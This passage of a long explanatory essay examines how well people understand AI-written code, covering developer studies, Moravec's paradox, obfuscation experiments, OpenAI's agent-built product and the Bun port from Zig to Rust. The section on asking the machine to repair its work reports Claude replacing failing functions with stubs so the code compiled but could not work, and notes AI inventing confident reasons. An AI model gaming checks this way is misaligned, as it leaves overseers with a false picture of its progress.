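If a programmer leaves out `await`, the line is still valid Python, but the program doesn't pause. Someone who has made this mistake and spent five minutes finding it will probably notice it later in a model's code, while someone whose assistant got it right every time may never learn why the word is there.

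The quiz tested the developers' knowledge of the Trio library, so the result suggests that they would be less prepared to check the next program that used it. It doesn't show that they misunderstood the code the assistant had written for them, because the quiz didn't cover their own programs. The result also covers only about an hour of work, and a developer who uses a library every day for a year has many more chances to learn it, with or without an assistant.

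### How people used the tools

Averages for AI users combine people who worked in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the assistant's users into six groups. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, about the same as the developers who had no assistant. Four people who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored only 24 per cent. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86 per cent, but two people are too few to base advice on.

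Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help compared with pasting it. So writing code yourself probably helps because you make the decisions, and someone copying a finished answer doesn't make any.

The other experiments had similar results. In Oertel and colleagues' study, people who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of their prompt from the task description took longer to find faults. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who accepted them without review. Even the file-by-file group did worse on average than the students who had written their own code. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the half of the students who understood the application better returned to code an average of 10.8 times after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the other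 half.

In all of these studies, people chose how to use the tool. Stronger programmers may check more because they know what to look for, and would have understood the code better anyway. Balepur's careful reviewers had scored higher on the web programming quiz before they started, although the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for those scores. To find out whether checking itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to review every change.

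### How well people judge their own understanding

Poor understanding is less dangerous if people know about it, because they can then read the code again or ask for help. Participants in these experiments generally had some idea of how well they understood the code. Before looking for faults, 33 of Oertel's participants rated their understanding of each program they had produced from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per fault. In Balepur's experiment, the students' ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores on the questions, partly because the agent users gave lower ratings and also scored lower than the other students. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who used the assistant also reported learning less.

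The ratings were much less useful for comparing programs. Of Oertel's 33 participants, 18 gave their own program and the model-assisted one the same rating, and the typical rating for both was 5, the highest possible. Twelve rated their own program higher, and three rated the model-assisted one higher. Later, in interviews, they all agreed that they generally understood generated code less well than their own. By then the experimenter had told them what the study was about, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

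Knowing that they understood less didn't make people check more. Oertel and colleagues expected that participants might use some of the time they saved to test their programs, but about as many ran the tests on the program they wrote with a model (27 of 35) as on the one they wrote alone (25). Ten participants admitted that they had only skimmed the generated code. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The students in Balepur's study preferred the agent to the chatbot even though they knew that the agent left them with a weaker understanding.

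People also can't tell from a general sense of understanding which line they have misread. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, the students first worked out what a program should return according to its description, and then what the generated code would return. Suppose the description asks for the highest temperature, and the code is the faulty function `highest` from earlier, which returns whichever number comes first. For the list 20, 24, 23, the description calls for 24, but the code returns 20. A student who trusts the description or the name will answer 24 both times. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said they had gone wrong because they assumed the code worked as described. Others may have assumed this without mentioning it, or may have misread the code and reached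 the same wrong answer by accident.

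## Whether people and machines find the same things hard

A processor runs gcc's nine bytes of machine code instantly, but most programmers would need a reference manual to work out what they do. Yet for decades computers failed at things people hardly notice doing, such as picking up a cup. People have used this contrast to predict what machine-written programs will be like, and have reached opposite conclusions. If the same code is hard for both models and people, developers who keep a system clear enough for their coding agents will also keep it clear for people.

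### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described how the field discovered that people and machines find different things hard. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In 1991, computers could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that moved the pieces would still have been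 complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought that people weren't very good at it but had never had any competition. William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion. Moravec estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and common sense.

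He wasn't writing about programming, but it seems to belong with arithmetic and chess, since our ancestors didn't need it to survive. If so, people may find programming hard because their brains aren't suited to it, and a machine might not have the same difficulties.

### A sense organ for code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then planning how to build an AI that could improve itself, drew that conclusion. In another passage, which Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes, he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to draw one pixel at a time and lacks even a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a "codic cortex" that an AI could have, which would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives images.

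His example was a program that plays noughts and crosses. A person works out what each line does, then builds an argument that the lines together play the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the argument matches the code and starts to reason from what the code is supposed to do. Students in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* may have done this when they predicted a faulty function's output from its description.

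An AI with a codic cortex would take in as much code at once as its working memory could hold. It would notice features of the code before thinking about their purpose, much as people see an edge before they think about what a knife is for. Yudkowsky suggested that it could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones. In the temperature function `report`, it would notice that `b` never goes down while the loop runs, and it would probably run into the empty-list fault without looking for it.

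*Sensory modality for code*, a later post about the idea, tries to work out how to build such a sense, starting with robot football. A vision program takes pixels from a camera above the pitch, groups those of the same colour into shapes, groups the shapes into robots and reports where each robot is. It discards texture because the AI doesn't need it. A similar program for code might replace groups of lines with boxes labelled with what the lines do, then group those boxes into larger ones. In `report`, the labels would be "find the largest" and "convert to Fahrenheit". The post's author couldn't work out how a program would choose these labels, because it would have to separate what the code does from how the code does it. The method also needs code that divides into parts, so it might not reveal much about something like Massalin's sign function.

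Foresight Institute doubts that a codic cortex would give an AI much of an advantage. It accepts that computers are faster at the detailed bookkeeping in programming, but argues that the hard part is inventing concepts and understanding the program's subject matter, which takes general intelligence. It also argues that people would have to understand how programming works before they could build a machine that programs. This second argument now looks weak, because developers have trained language models to write programs without having a theory of how programming works.

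Language models don't have a codic cortex in Yudkowsky's sense. They can take in a whole file at once, but they read it as text and don't run each line on a thousand inputs unless somebody gives them the tools. Because they learned from human code, they may depend on the same cues as human readers. Researchers can test this by changing the names in a program.

### Two predictions from failures at simple tasks

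Suppose a machine can write programs but fails at a puzzle that most people find easy. One prediction is that a machine this limited is unlikely to write programs too intricate for its makers to understand, so they will be able to read its code at least until it improves.

The rival prediction is that the machine's abilities develop in a different order from people's, so it might write code nobody can follow while it still fails at the puzzle. Moravec's example of such uneven ability is a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. That mistake would be weak evidence of how well the program diagnoses infections.

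The first prediction assumes that people and machines find the same things hard, and that obscure code takes more ability to write than clear code. The second assumption is doubtful. Beginners often write tangled programs because they can't find a simpler way. Massalin's superoptimizer only tried out sequences of instructions, yet it produced a function that experienced programmers would need explained to them. So the prediction is wrong about machines in general, but it could still be right about language models.

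### What early code models wrote

OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, was one of the first language models that could write useful functions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on 164 short problems that each required one function. It solved 28.8 per cent of them on the first attempt.

Researchers also gave an early model tasks that combined several easy steps, such as putting a text in lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of about two to three. If a model manages 40 per cent of tasks with two steps and its success rate halves with each further step, it will manage only 5 per cent of tasks with five. A person who can program two such steps can usually program five, so even for this early model, difficulty didn't increase in quite the same way as it does for people.

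In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench, a test in which models try to fix 2,294 problems that people had reported in real Python projects. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent, or about 45. The models' changes were typically less than half as long as those written by people and rarely touched more than one file. These early systems wrote mostly short, simple code, which fits the first prediction.

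But a model that imitates human code would probably write readable functions whether it was weak or strong, so comparing weaker and stronger models gives better evidence about the cause. If weakness had kept the code readable, the C compiler that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 2026 should have been much stranger than anything Codex wrote. The compiler's familiar design suggests that imitation mattered more.

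### Games that people can solve

The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, could write most of a working compiler, which is hard for people, but it did very badly at games that people can learn just by playing them. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. They have no instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, the best of any leading model at the time of release.

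This supports the rival prediction's premise but not its conclusion, because the compiler wasn't opaque. A machine whose abilities develop in a different order from people's could in principle write opaque code before it can play simple games, but only if something also made it abandon the human habits it has learned.

Models then improved quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. These scores depend on the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is used to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing how much of a long session the model has to deal with at once. Part of Astra's difficulty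 with the standard harness may therefore have been keeping track of a long game rather than working out the rules.

An argument based on what machines fail at can go out of date within months. Anyone who cites ARC-AGI-3 to show that models fail at simple things must now specify the model and harness.

### People and models reading obfuscated code

A more direct way to compare people and models is to give them the same programs to read. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, began with people. They recruited 50 computer science undergraduates and gave each of them 75 minutes to predict the output of 12 short functions, without running the code or using any other tools. The functions came from a set of 20, half in JavaScript and half in Python. One of them, written here in Python, works like this:

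```python
def myFunct(n):
    if n == 0 or n == 1:
        return 0
    if n == 2:
        return 1
    return myFunct(n-1) + myFunct(n-2) + myFunct(n-3)
```

The sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7. From the fourth number on, each number is the sum of the three before it. The students had to work out `myFunct(14)`, which is 927.

The researchers prepared five versions of every function, and each student saw only one version of any function. Some versions had meaningless names. Others had misleading ones, so that `myFunct` became `smoothArea` and `n` became `_lastNSecs`. In others, the researchers left the names alone but obscured the order in which the steps run. For example, this is a needlessly complicated way to add two numbers:

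```python
def add(a, b):
    s = 0
    while s < 2:
        if s == 0:
            total = a + b
        if s == 1:
            return total
        s = s + 1
```

The hardest version combined meaningless names with this kind of rearrangement. The students' answers were correct this often:

| Version | All | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 21.3% | 52.5% |
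| Misleading names | 38.0% | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Rearranged steps | 34.1% | 25.8% | 42.6% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged steps | 31.1% | 15.9% | 48.2% |

The overall drop from 40.5 to 31.1 per cent comes entirely from JavaScript, and it is fairly weak evidence that obfuscation makes a difference. If obfuscation made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up about once in eight experiments, even if every answer were independent of the others. The drop in JavaScript alone, however, is much too big to dismiss as chance.

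In Python, the students did better when the names were meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names encouraged students to guess, and that meaningless ones made them trace the code more carefully. The Python increase might also be due to chance. The researchers used different obfuscation programs for the two languages, which makes the results harder to compare.

The students' response times fit the idea that names act as shortcuts. The students took about 140 seconds on average for the original versions and roughly a minute longer for the obfuscated ones. When the names were misleading, students who answered correctly tended to take longer than those who answered incorrectly, probably because they ignored the names and checked what the code did.

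Predicting a program's output tests more than understanding. A student could see that `myFunct` adds the previous three numbers and still make an arithmetic mistake. When the function had its original or misleading names, only one of the 12 answers was right. Many of the wrong answers were small numbers such as 3 or 5, so some students probably guessed instead of doing the sums.

In June 2026, Le and colleagues gave the same functions to seven language models. Four were reasoning-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them to write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers then compared which versions the students and each model found hard. In the last column, 1 would mean that a model and the students ranked them in exactly the same order of difficulty, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated:

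| Model | Reasoning-tuned | Original | Misleading names | Both changes | Match with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 63.8% | 51.8% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | yes | 45.0% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini | yes | 6.0% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | no | 15.6% | 12.4% | 19.8% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | no | 9.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 0.10 |
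| CodeLlama-7B | no | 12.4% | 9.6% | 11.4% | 0.02 |

Only the reasoning-tuned models shared the students' pattern of difficulty to any clear extent, and even their match was modest. Phi-4 Mini's correlation of 0.47 means that its ranking and the students' have only about a fifth of their variation in common. Phi-4 Mini was also nearly always wrong. A model can match people's order of difficulty fairly well if its few correct answers are mostly on versions that people find easy, but such a model is too unreliable to use for reading code.

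The most accurate model did as well with meaningless names as with the originals, so it could evidently follow the code without useful names. With misleading names, its accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the students. Names therefore influenced the model as well as people, and apparently influenced it more, whereas a reader with Yudkowsky's codic cortex should be affected by them much less.

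Le and colleagues also point out that the most experienced programmers didn't follow the general decline. Their accuracy rose from 40.5 per cent on the original code to 55.6 per cent with misleading names, and was still 37.5 per cent on the hardest version. No model showed the same pattern. But these "experts" appear to be students who reported more than a year's experience with the language. Judging by the published percentages, the 55.6 per cent figure is based on only 27 answers, so the rise could easily be chance.

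Effort didn't grow in quite the same way for students and models either. The students' average time rose with the first kind of obfuscation and then stayed about level. In a separate test on 50 other functions, the models' reasoning tended to get longer as the obfuscation got stronger. But when the models were right, they wrote an average of about 911 tokens for the original code and 976 when its steps were rearranged, only 7 per cent more.

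All seven models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They came out between 2023 and mid-2025 and are much weaker than the systems developers use for coding in 2026. A current leading model might get nearly all of these functions right, in which case the researchers would need longer or stranger programs to test whether it still had trouble in the same places as people.

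### Predicting which code people will understand

*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on code from real projects. It uses data from an earlier study in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 assessments of Java snippets. The participants first said whether they understood a snippet and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. They said they understood it in 69.5 per cent of cases, but answered at least half of the questions correctly in only 50.2 per cent.

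The researchers gave the same questions to nine language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They counted a snippet as understandable to a model if the model got at least half of its questions right. They also had each model summarise every snippet 50 times and checked whether the summaries agreed, on the theory that a model that doesn't understand the code will describe it in different ways. But a model can repeat the same wrong description, so two further measures used newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write a summary for comparison or to judge the summaries directly.

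They measured how well the models matched people mainly with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of snippets the model classed as understandable that people had understood. Recall is the share of snippets people had understood that the model classed as understandable. On the multiple-choice questions, several models scored about 72 per cent, which Rong and colleagues describe as partial alignment with people.

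That score is less impressive than it looks. People understood 57 per cent of the snippets in this comparison. A program that labelled every snippet understandable, without analysing any of them, would have a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score would be 2 × 0.57 × 1 / 1.57, or about 73 per cent.

Another measure, AUC, doesn't reward this. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a snippet people understood than to one they didn't. Random guessing gets 50 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions, the models got between 47 and 59 per cent, so they were poor at predicting which snippets people would find hard.

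Rong and colleagues found the best match with professional developers, for whom some F1 scores exceeded 87 per cent. These high scores also mostly reflect how often the readers understood the code. Judging from the published scores, professionals understood about 76 per cent of the snippets and undergraduates about 42 per cent, so a model that called every snippet understandable would get an F1 score of 86 per cent for professionals and only 59 per cent for undergraduates. The models showed some signs of a real match with professionals. On one of the summary measures, their highest AUC values for this group ranged from 59 to 71 per cent, but these were the best results from a range of settings. Telling a model to answer as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer didn't reliably improve the match with either group.

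As in the obfuscation study, most of the models were old by the time the results appeared. The snippets came from open-source projects, so the study doesn't show whether models can predict when people will struggle with machine-written code. Rong and colleagues suggest that models could stand in for professional developers in large studies of how understandable code is. Their results don't support this yet, because a model that rates almost every program as understandable can't help researchers find the ones people can't follow.

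## The view that nobody needs to read the code

Some developers think it hardly matters whether machine-written code is hard to follow, because people will stop reading it. In their view, a person should state what a program must do, check that it does it, and leave the code to machines. For the temperature function `report`, that person would ask for the highest reading in Fahrenheit, decide what should happen when there are no readings, and try the result on a few lists without looking at the loop.

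People already see no need to read the output of compilers, but they can read the source code instead. A request in English leaves most of the details open, so people who don't read an agent's code have to rely much more on checking how the program behaves.

### A product that nobody typed

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI started a new software product and decided that nobody would write any of its code by hand. Five months later, according to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), the project contained about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with OpenAI's 2021 model, had written all of them. Three engineers, later seven, had merged about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about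 ten times as long.

An engineer on this team describes a task and starts the agent. The agent makes the change, reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, and keeps revising until those agents approve it. It can also start the product, operate it through a browser and record a video of a bug before and after fixing it. People may review a change but aren't required to.

The team organised the project mainly so that agents could understand it. An agent can use only what it can look up while it works, so it misses any decision that the engineers reached in a chat and didn't write down in the project. The team therefore keeps its plans and design decisions next to the code. They first put all the instructions in one long file, but it left the agent less room for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents.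 They also preferred older, "boring" technologies, which agents tend to know well from training, and divided each part of the product into fixed layers. Automatic checks reject code that depends on a layer it shouldn't use.

Most of this would also help a new employee, a comparison Lopopolo makes. He accepts that the code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. But the team still relies on human taste. When an engineer objects to something in a review, the team turns the objection into documentation or an automatic check, which applies to all later code. This requires somebody to look at enough of the code to object to it.

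The engineers also found that bad code spread because Codex copied patterns already in the project, including poor ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Now agents regularly search for code that breaks the team's written rules and propose repairs. An engineer can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in people believing that agents can maintain large programs. Böckeler (2026) makes this point in *Harness Engineering* and also complains that the account omits how the team verified what the product does. The agents tried out their fixes in the running product, but Lopopolo doesn't report how often the product failed or how many bugs its users found. His account is good evidence that a small team can build a useful internal product without typing or routinely reading its code. It is much weaker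 evidence about maintenance, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

### How long the code would take to read

Lopopolo's figures make it possible to estimate how much reading the team avoided. He gives an average of 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day:

- 1,000,000 lines / 1,500 changes = about 667 lines per change
- 667 lines × 3.5 changes = about 2,300 lines per engineer per day
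- 2,300 lines / 400 lines per hour = about 6 hours of reading per day

The reading rate of 400 lines an hour is an assumption. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would take nearly 12 hours a day. The 3.5 changes a day are also a little uncertain. Three engineers who merged 1,500 changes in five months would have averaged about 4.6 each per weekday, so Lopopolo may have counted weekends or allowed for the larger team. At 4.6 changes a day, the reading would take nearly 8 hours at 400 lines an hour.

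The estimate includes documentation and configuration files, which people may be able to skim. But it is based on the project's final size, so it omits lines the agents wrote and later replaced. It also omits the time a reader needs to look up the surrounding code, ask for corrections and read the new version. Someone who had read all 1,500 changes might still not know how the whole product worked.

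The team could probably have read all the code and still saved a lot of time. If the engineers worked eight hours a day and each day's output took another six hours to read, five months of work would have taken almost nine. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken about fifty. These figures support the claim that reading every line would have taken a lot of time, but not that it would have been impossible. Reading will take up a larger share of the time, though, if agents need less direction and people don't read any faster.

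### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves once the program no longer needs it. Mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents or automatically handles many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust.

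*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude, with up to 64 working at once, rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

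In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would release it later. But Rust was also going to release that memory automatically at the end of the current step, so the library would have used it after it was released and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. A copy of Claude reviewing the code found the fault before Sumner merged the change.

Bun also had a large set of tests written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so the same tests could check both. On one version of Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed all the tests on every supported system. It still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. A simplified version of one looks like this:

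```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(name) == expected);
```

This line adds a file to a list and checks the result. In Zig, the equivalent line runs in every version of the program. In Rust, the compiler removes a `debug_assert!` line from the version that users get, so that version stopped adding the file, although the version that developers use for finding bugs still worked. Sumner says that most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code could easily have missed these faults too, so they aren't a strong argument for reading every line.

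Anthropic now uses the Rust version of Bun in its own coding tool, Claude Code. Willison found evidence of this in his copy of the tool, which contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't generally available yet.

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours, or well over a year, to read them once. But Sumner monitored the agents' work for most of the 11 days and compared much of the Rust code with the Zig original. He also had Claude keep the old structure, so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the new one. In Naur's terms, the team kept most of its theory of the program. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can rewrite a large program when people understand the original and have thorough tests for it, but it provides little evidence about programs that nobody has ever understood.

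### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by the number of changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He had also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

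Active developers made an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to AI use and the rest to company-wide trends. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

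The company responded mainly by having AI review more of the code. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give roughly the following numbers for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
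| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

So people reviewed more code, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. Reading speed probably isn't the whole explanation, because the median change in April 2026 had 61 lines, which someone could read in about nine minutes at 400 lines an hour. Reviewers also have to interrupt their own work, find out what each change is for and decide whether it is a good idea.

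People who defend not reading the code can point out that nothing obviously went wrong. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data didn't cover failures that affected customers or how hard the code had become to maintain. A team that stops understanding part of its system may not find out until it has to change that part. The company was unusually well placed to use AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so other companies may get different results.

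### What a team loses

The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey objects that a program can work well while the people responsible for it forget how it works. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. About halfway through the term, simple changes began to break other parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, known as technical debt, but when Storey talked to them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey told LeadDev that in one case the rest of the team had relied on one person to supervise the AI, and that this person didn't really understand the code either.

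Oertel and colleagues use "cognitive debt" for gaps in a person's or a team's understanding, while Storey uses it for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding. She distinguishes it from intent debt, which builds up when nobody records a program's goals and the reasons behind it. In an invoicing program, writing the tax rate separately in twelve places would be technical debt. If nobody on the team could predict what would happen when the rate changed, the team would have cognitive debt. A rule that exempts one customer from tax would be intent debt if nobody had recorded the reason.

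AI can reduce the first kind of debt while increasing the other two. An agent could put the tax rate in one place within minutes, and the team might accept the change without learning anything about how the program calculates tax. Storey also warns against having AI write the documentation if nobody then works to understand it, because the team will look better informed than it is.

Her student team is weak evidence that AI was to blame. Student teams have always rushed, and she doesn't compare this one with a team that worked without AI. The code may also have been messy enough to cause trouble by itself.

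Storey thinks a team needs enough understanding between its members to change the system safely, but she doesn't claim that anyone has to understand all of it. In a blog post (Storey, 2026), she suggested that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before users get it. At the OpenAI team's pace, that would take at least the six hours of reading a day that the team chose to avoid.

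*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar experiences among working programmers in 76 articles and reports, mostly by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. The writers describe teams that notice the problem only when someone has to make a difficult change or deal with a failure. Until then, the tests pass and new features keep appearing. One writer says that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another thinks the end of an agent's session is worse than an engineer's departure, because the engineer at least leaves notes and messages behind.

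Several of the writers would accept less understanding of throwaway prototypes than of systems a company will maintain for years. One says people should take particular responsibility for code that handles logins, payments or deleting data. This seems more sensible than a single rule for all software, since a mistake in an experimental screen layout does much less harm than one that deletes customers' records.

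The review can show what goes wrong, but not how often. The researchers searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find programmers who had stopped reading code and had no trouble. They deliberately didn't count how many sources reported each problem. The sources also aren't independent of Storey, who co-wrote the review. The number of articles peaked the month after her blog post, and many responded to it.

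### Whether structure matters when only machines edit

If nobody reads a program, some rules of good programming may become unnecessary. People avoid long functions because they can keep only so much in mind. They avoid repeating code because they may change one copy and forget another. An agent that can reliably find every copy has less reason to avoid repetition.

One programmer argues that structure could still matter, because there will always be several ways to write a program and some will be harder for machines to change. Suppose an invoicing program adds 20 per cent tax in forty places. Most contain `0.20`, but one multiplies by `1.2` and another divides by 5. When the rate goes up, an agent that searches for `0.20` will miss those two. A more careful agent may find them by reading the whole program, but that will take longer and cost more than changing a single line in a program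 that defines the rate once.

OpenAI's experience supports this. The team had to stop bad patterns from spreading even though agents did all the editing. Patel and colleagues also found that agents usually did worse when they built on code written by agents than on code written by people.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), by some of the researchers behind the *Echoes of AI* experiment, tested whether code that is easier for people is also easier for models. The researchers had AI systems refactor code (improve its structure without changing what it does). Medium-sized models broke code less often when it had a high CodeHealth score. Claude Code showed no significant difference, partly because it tended to make cautious changes. The study included too little very bad code to show whether Claude Code would struggle with it. The benefit of clear structure may therefore shrink as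 models improve, or stronger models may have trouble only with code that is worse than most of the code tested.

Machines may also need code to be organised differently from the way people have learned to value. They might work well with code that people find hopelessly repetitive and have trouble with code that people find tidy. Developers who optimised only for machines would then lose the readability they now get almost by accident. If the machines eventually ran into problems with their own code, people might not be able to recognise the cause.

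### Asking the machine to explain or repair its work

Defenders of this view answer most of these objections by saying that people can ask an agent to explain the program when they need to understand it and to repair it when it breaks. Storey notes that some people compare this to management, since managers have always had to trust work they don't understand in detail.

This view is convincing when people can reliably tell whether the agent succeeded. Sumner's team could run the old and new versions of Bun on the same tests. OpenAI's engineers could watch a video of a bug and another of the repaired product. In an internal product, a bad change also does limited harm, and an agent can correct it quickly. Lopopolo says that the team merges changes with few obstacles because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That wouldn't be true if a program sent payments to the wrong accounts.

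An agent can also pass a check without achieving the check's purpose. During the Bun port, Sumner wanted every part of the new code to compile. Claude took this as permission to replace functions that caused errors with stubs, which are placeholders that don't do the function's job. The code then compiled but couldn't have worked. Someone who checked only whether it compiled would have thought the work was going well, but Sumner was monitoring the output, so he noticed and changed the instructions. Bun's tests would probably have exposed the stubs later, but most programs have far fewer tests.

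Explanations have a different weakness, which is that an agent can only guess at reasons nobody recorded. It can read the invoicing program and correctly report that one customer pays no tax, but it may have no way to find out why. A programmer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review complained that AI invents confident reasons when it should admit that it doesn't know. OpenAI stores plans and decisions in the project, which helps only with the reasons that somebody thought to record. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that links user needs and design decisions to the relevant code and tests. AI suggests links and looks for outdated ones, but people decide which are right.

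The comparison with managers is also less reassuring because a manager who doesn't understand a program usually employs someone who does, and can ask another engineer to take over if that person fails. A team that has never read its code can replace one agent with another, but the new agent has to work from the same code and records. If no available agent can repair the program, people will have to learn it while it is broken. For a project the size of OpenAI's, reading the code once would take about 2,500 hours. Several engineers could divide the work, but each would then know only part of the system.

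## What explaining a machine-written program would require

Engineers who have to repair a program that only agents have read will first need an explanation of it. A good explanation should enable them to predict the program's output for an input they haven't seen, find a fault in the program, and change it without breaking anything. It is easy to settle for a vaguer one, such as "This function works out what the customer owes", which doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repair the function.

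These abilities don't always go together. A cashier who has used the same till for years may predict its totals accurately without knowing where to look when it goes wrong. A security specialist may find a flaw in a program without knowing enough about the rest of the program to fix the flaw safely.

### Names, parts, reasons and length

Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery, or nothing if the goods cost £50 or more. This function calculates the bill:

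```python
def amount_due(prices, voucher):
    goods = sum(prices)
    delivery = 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
    # Ignore the voucher when setting the delivery charge. Customers
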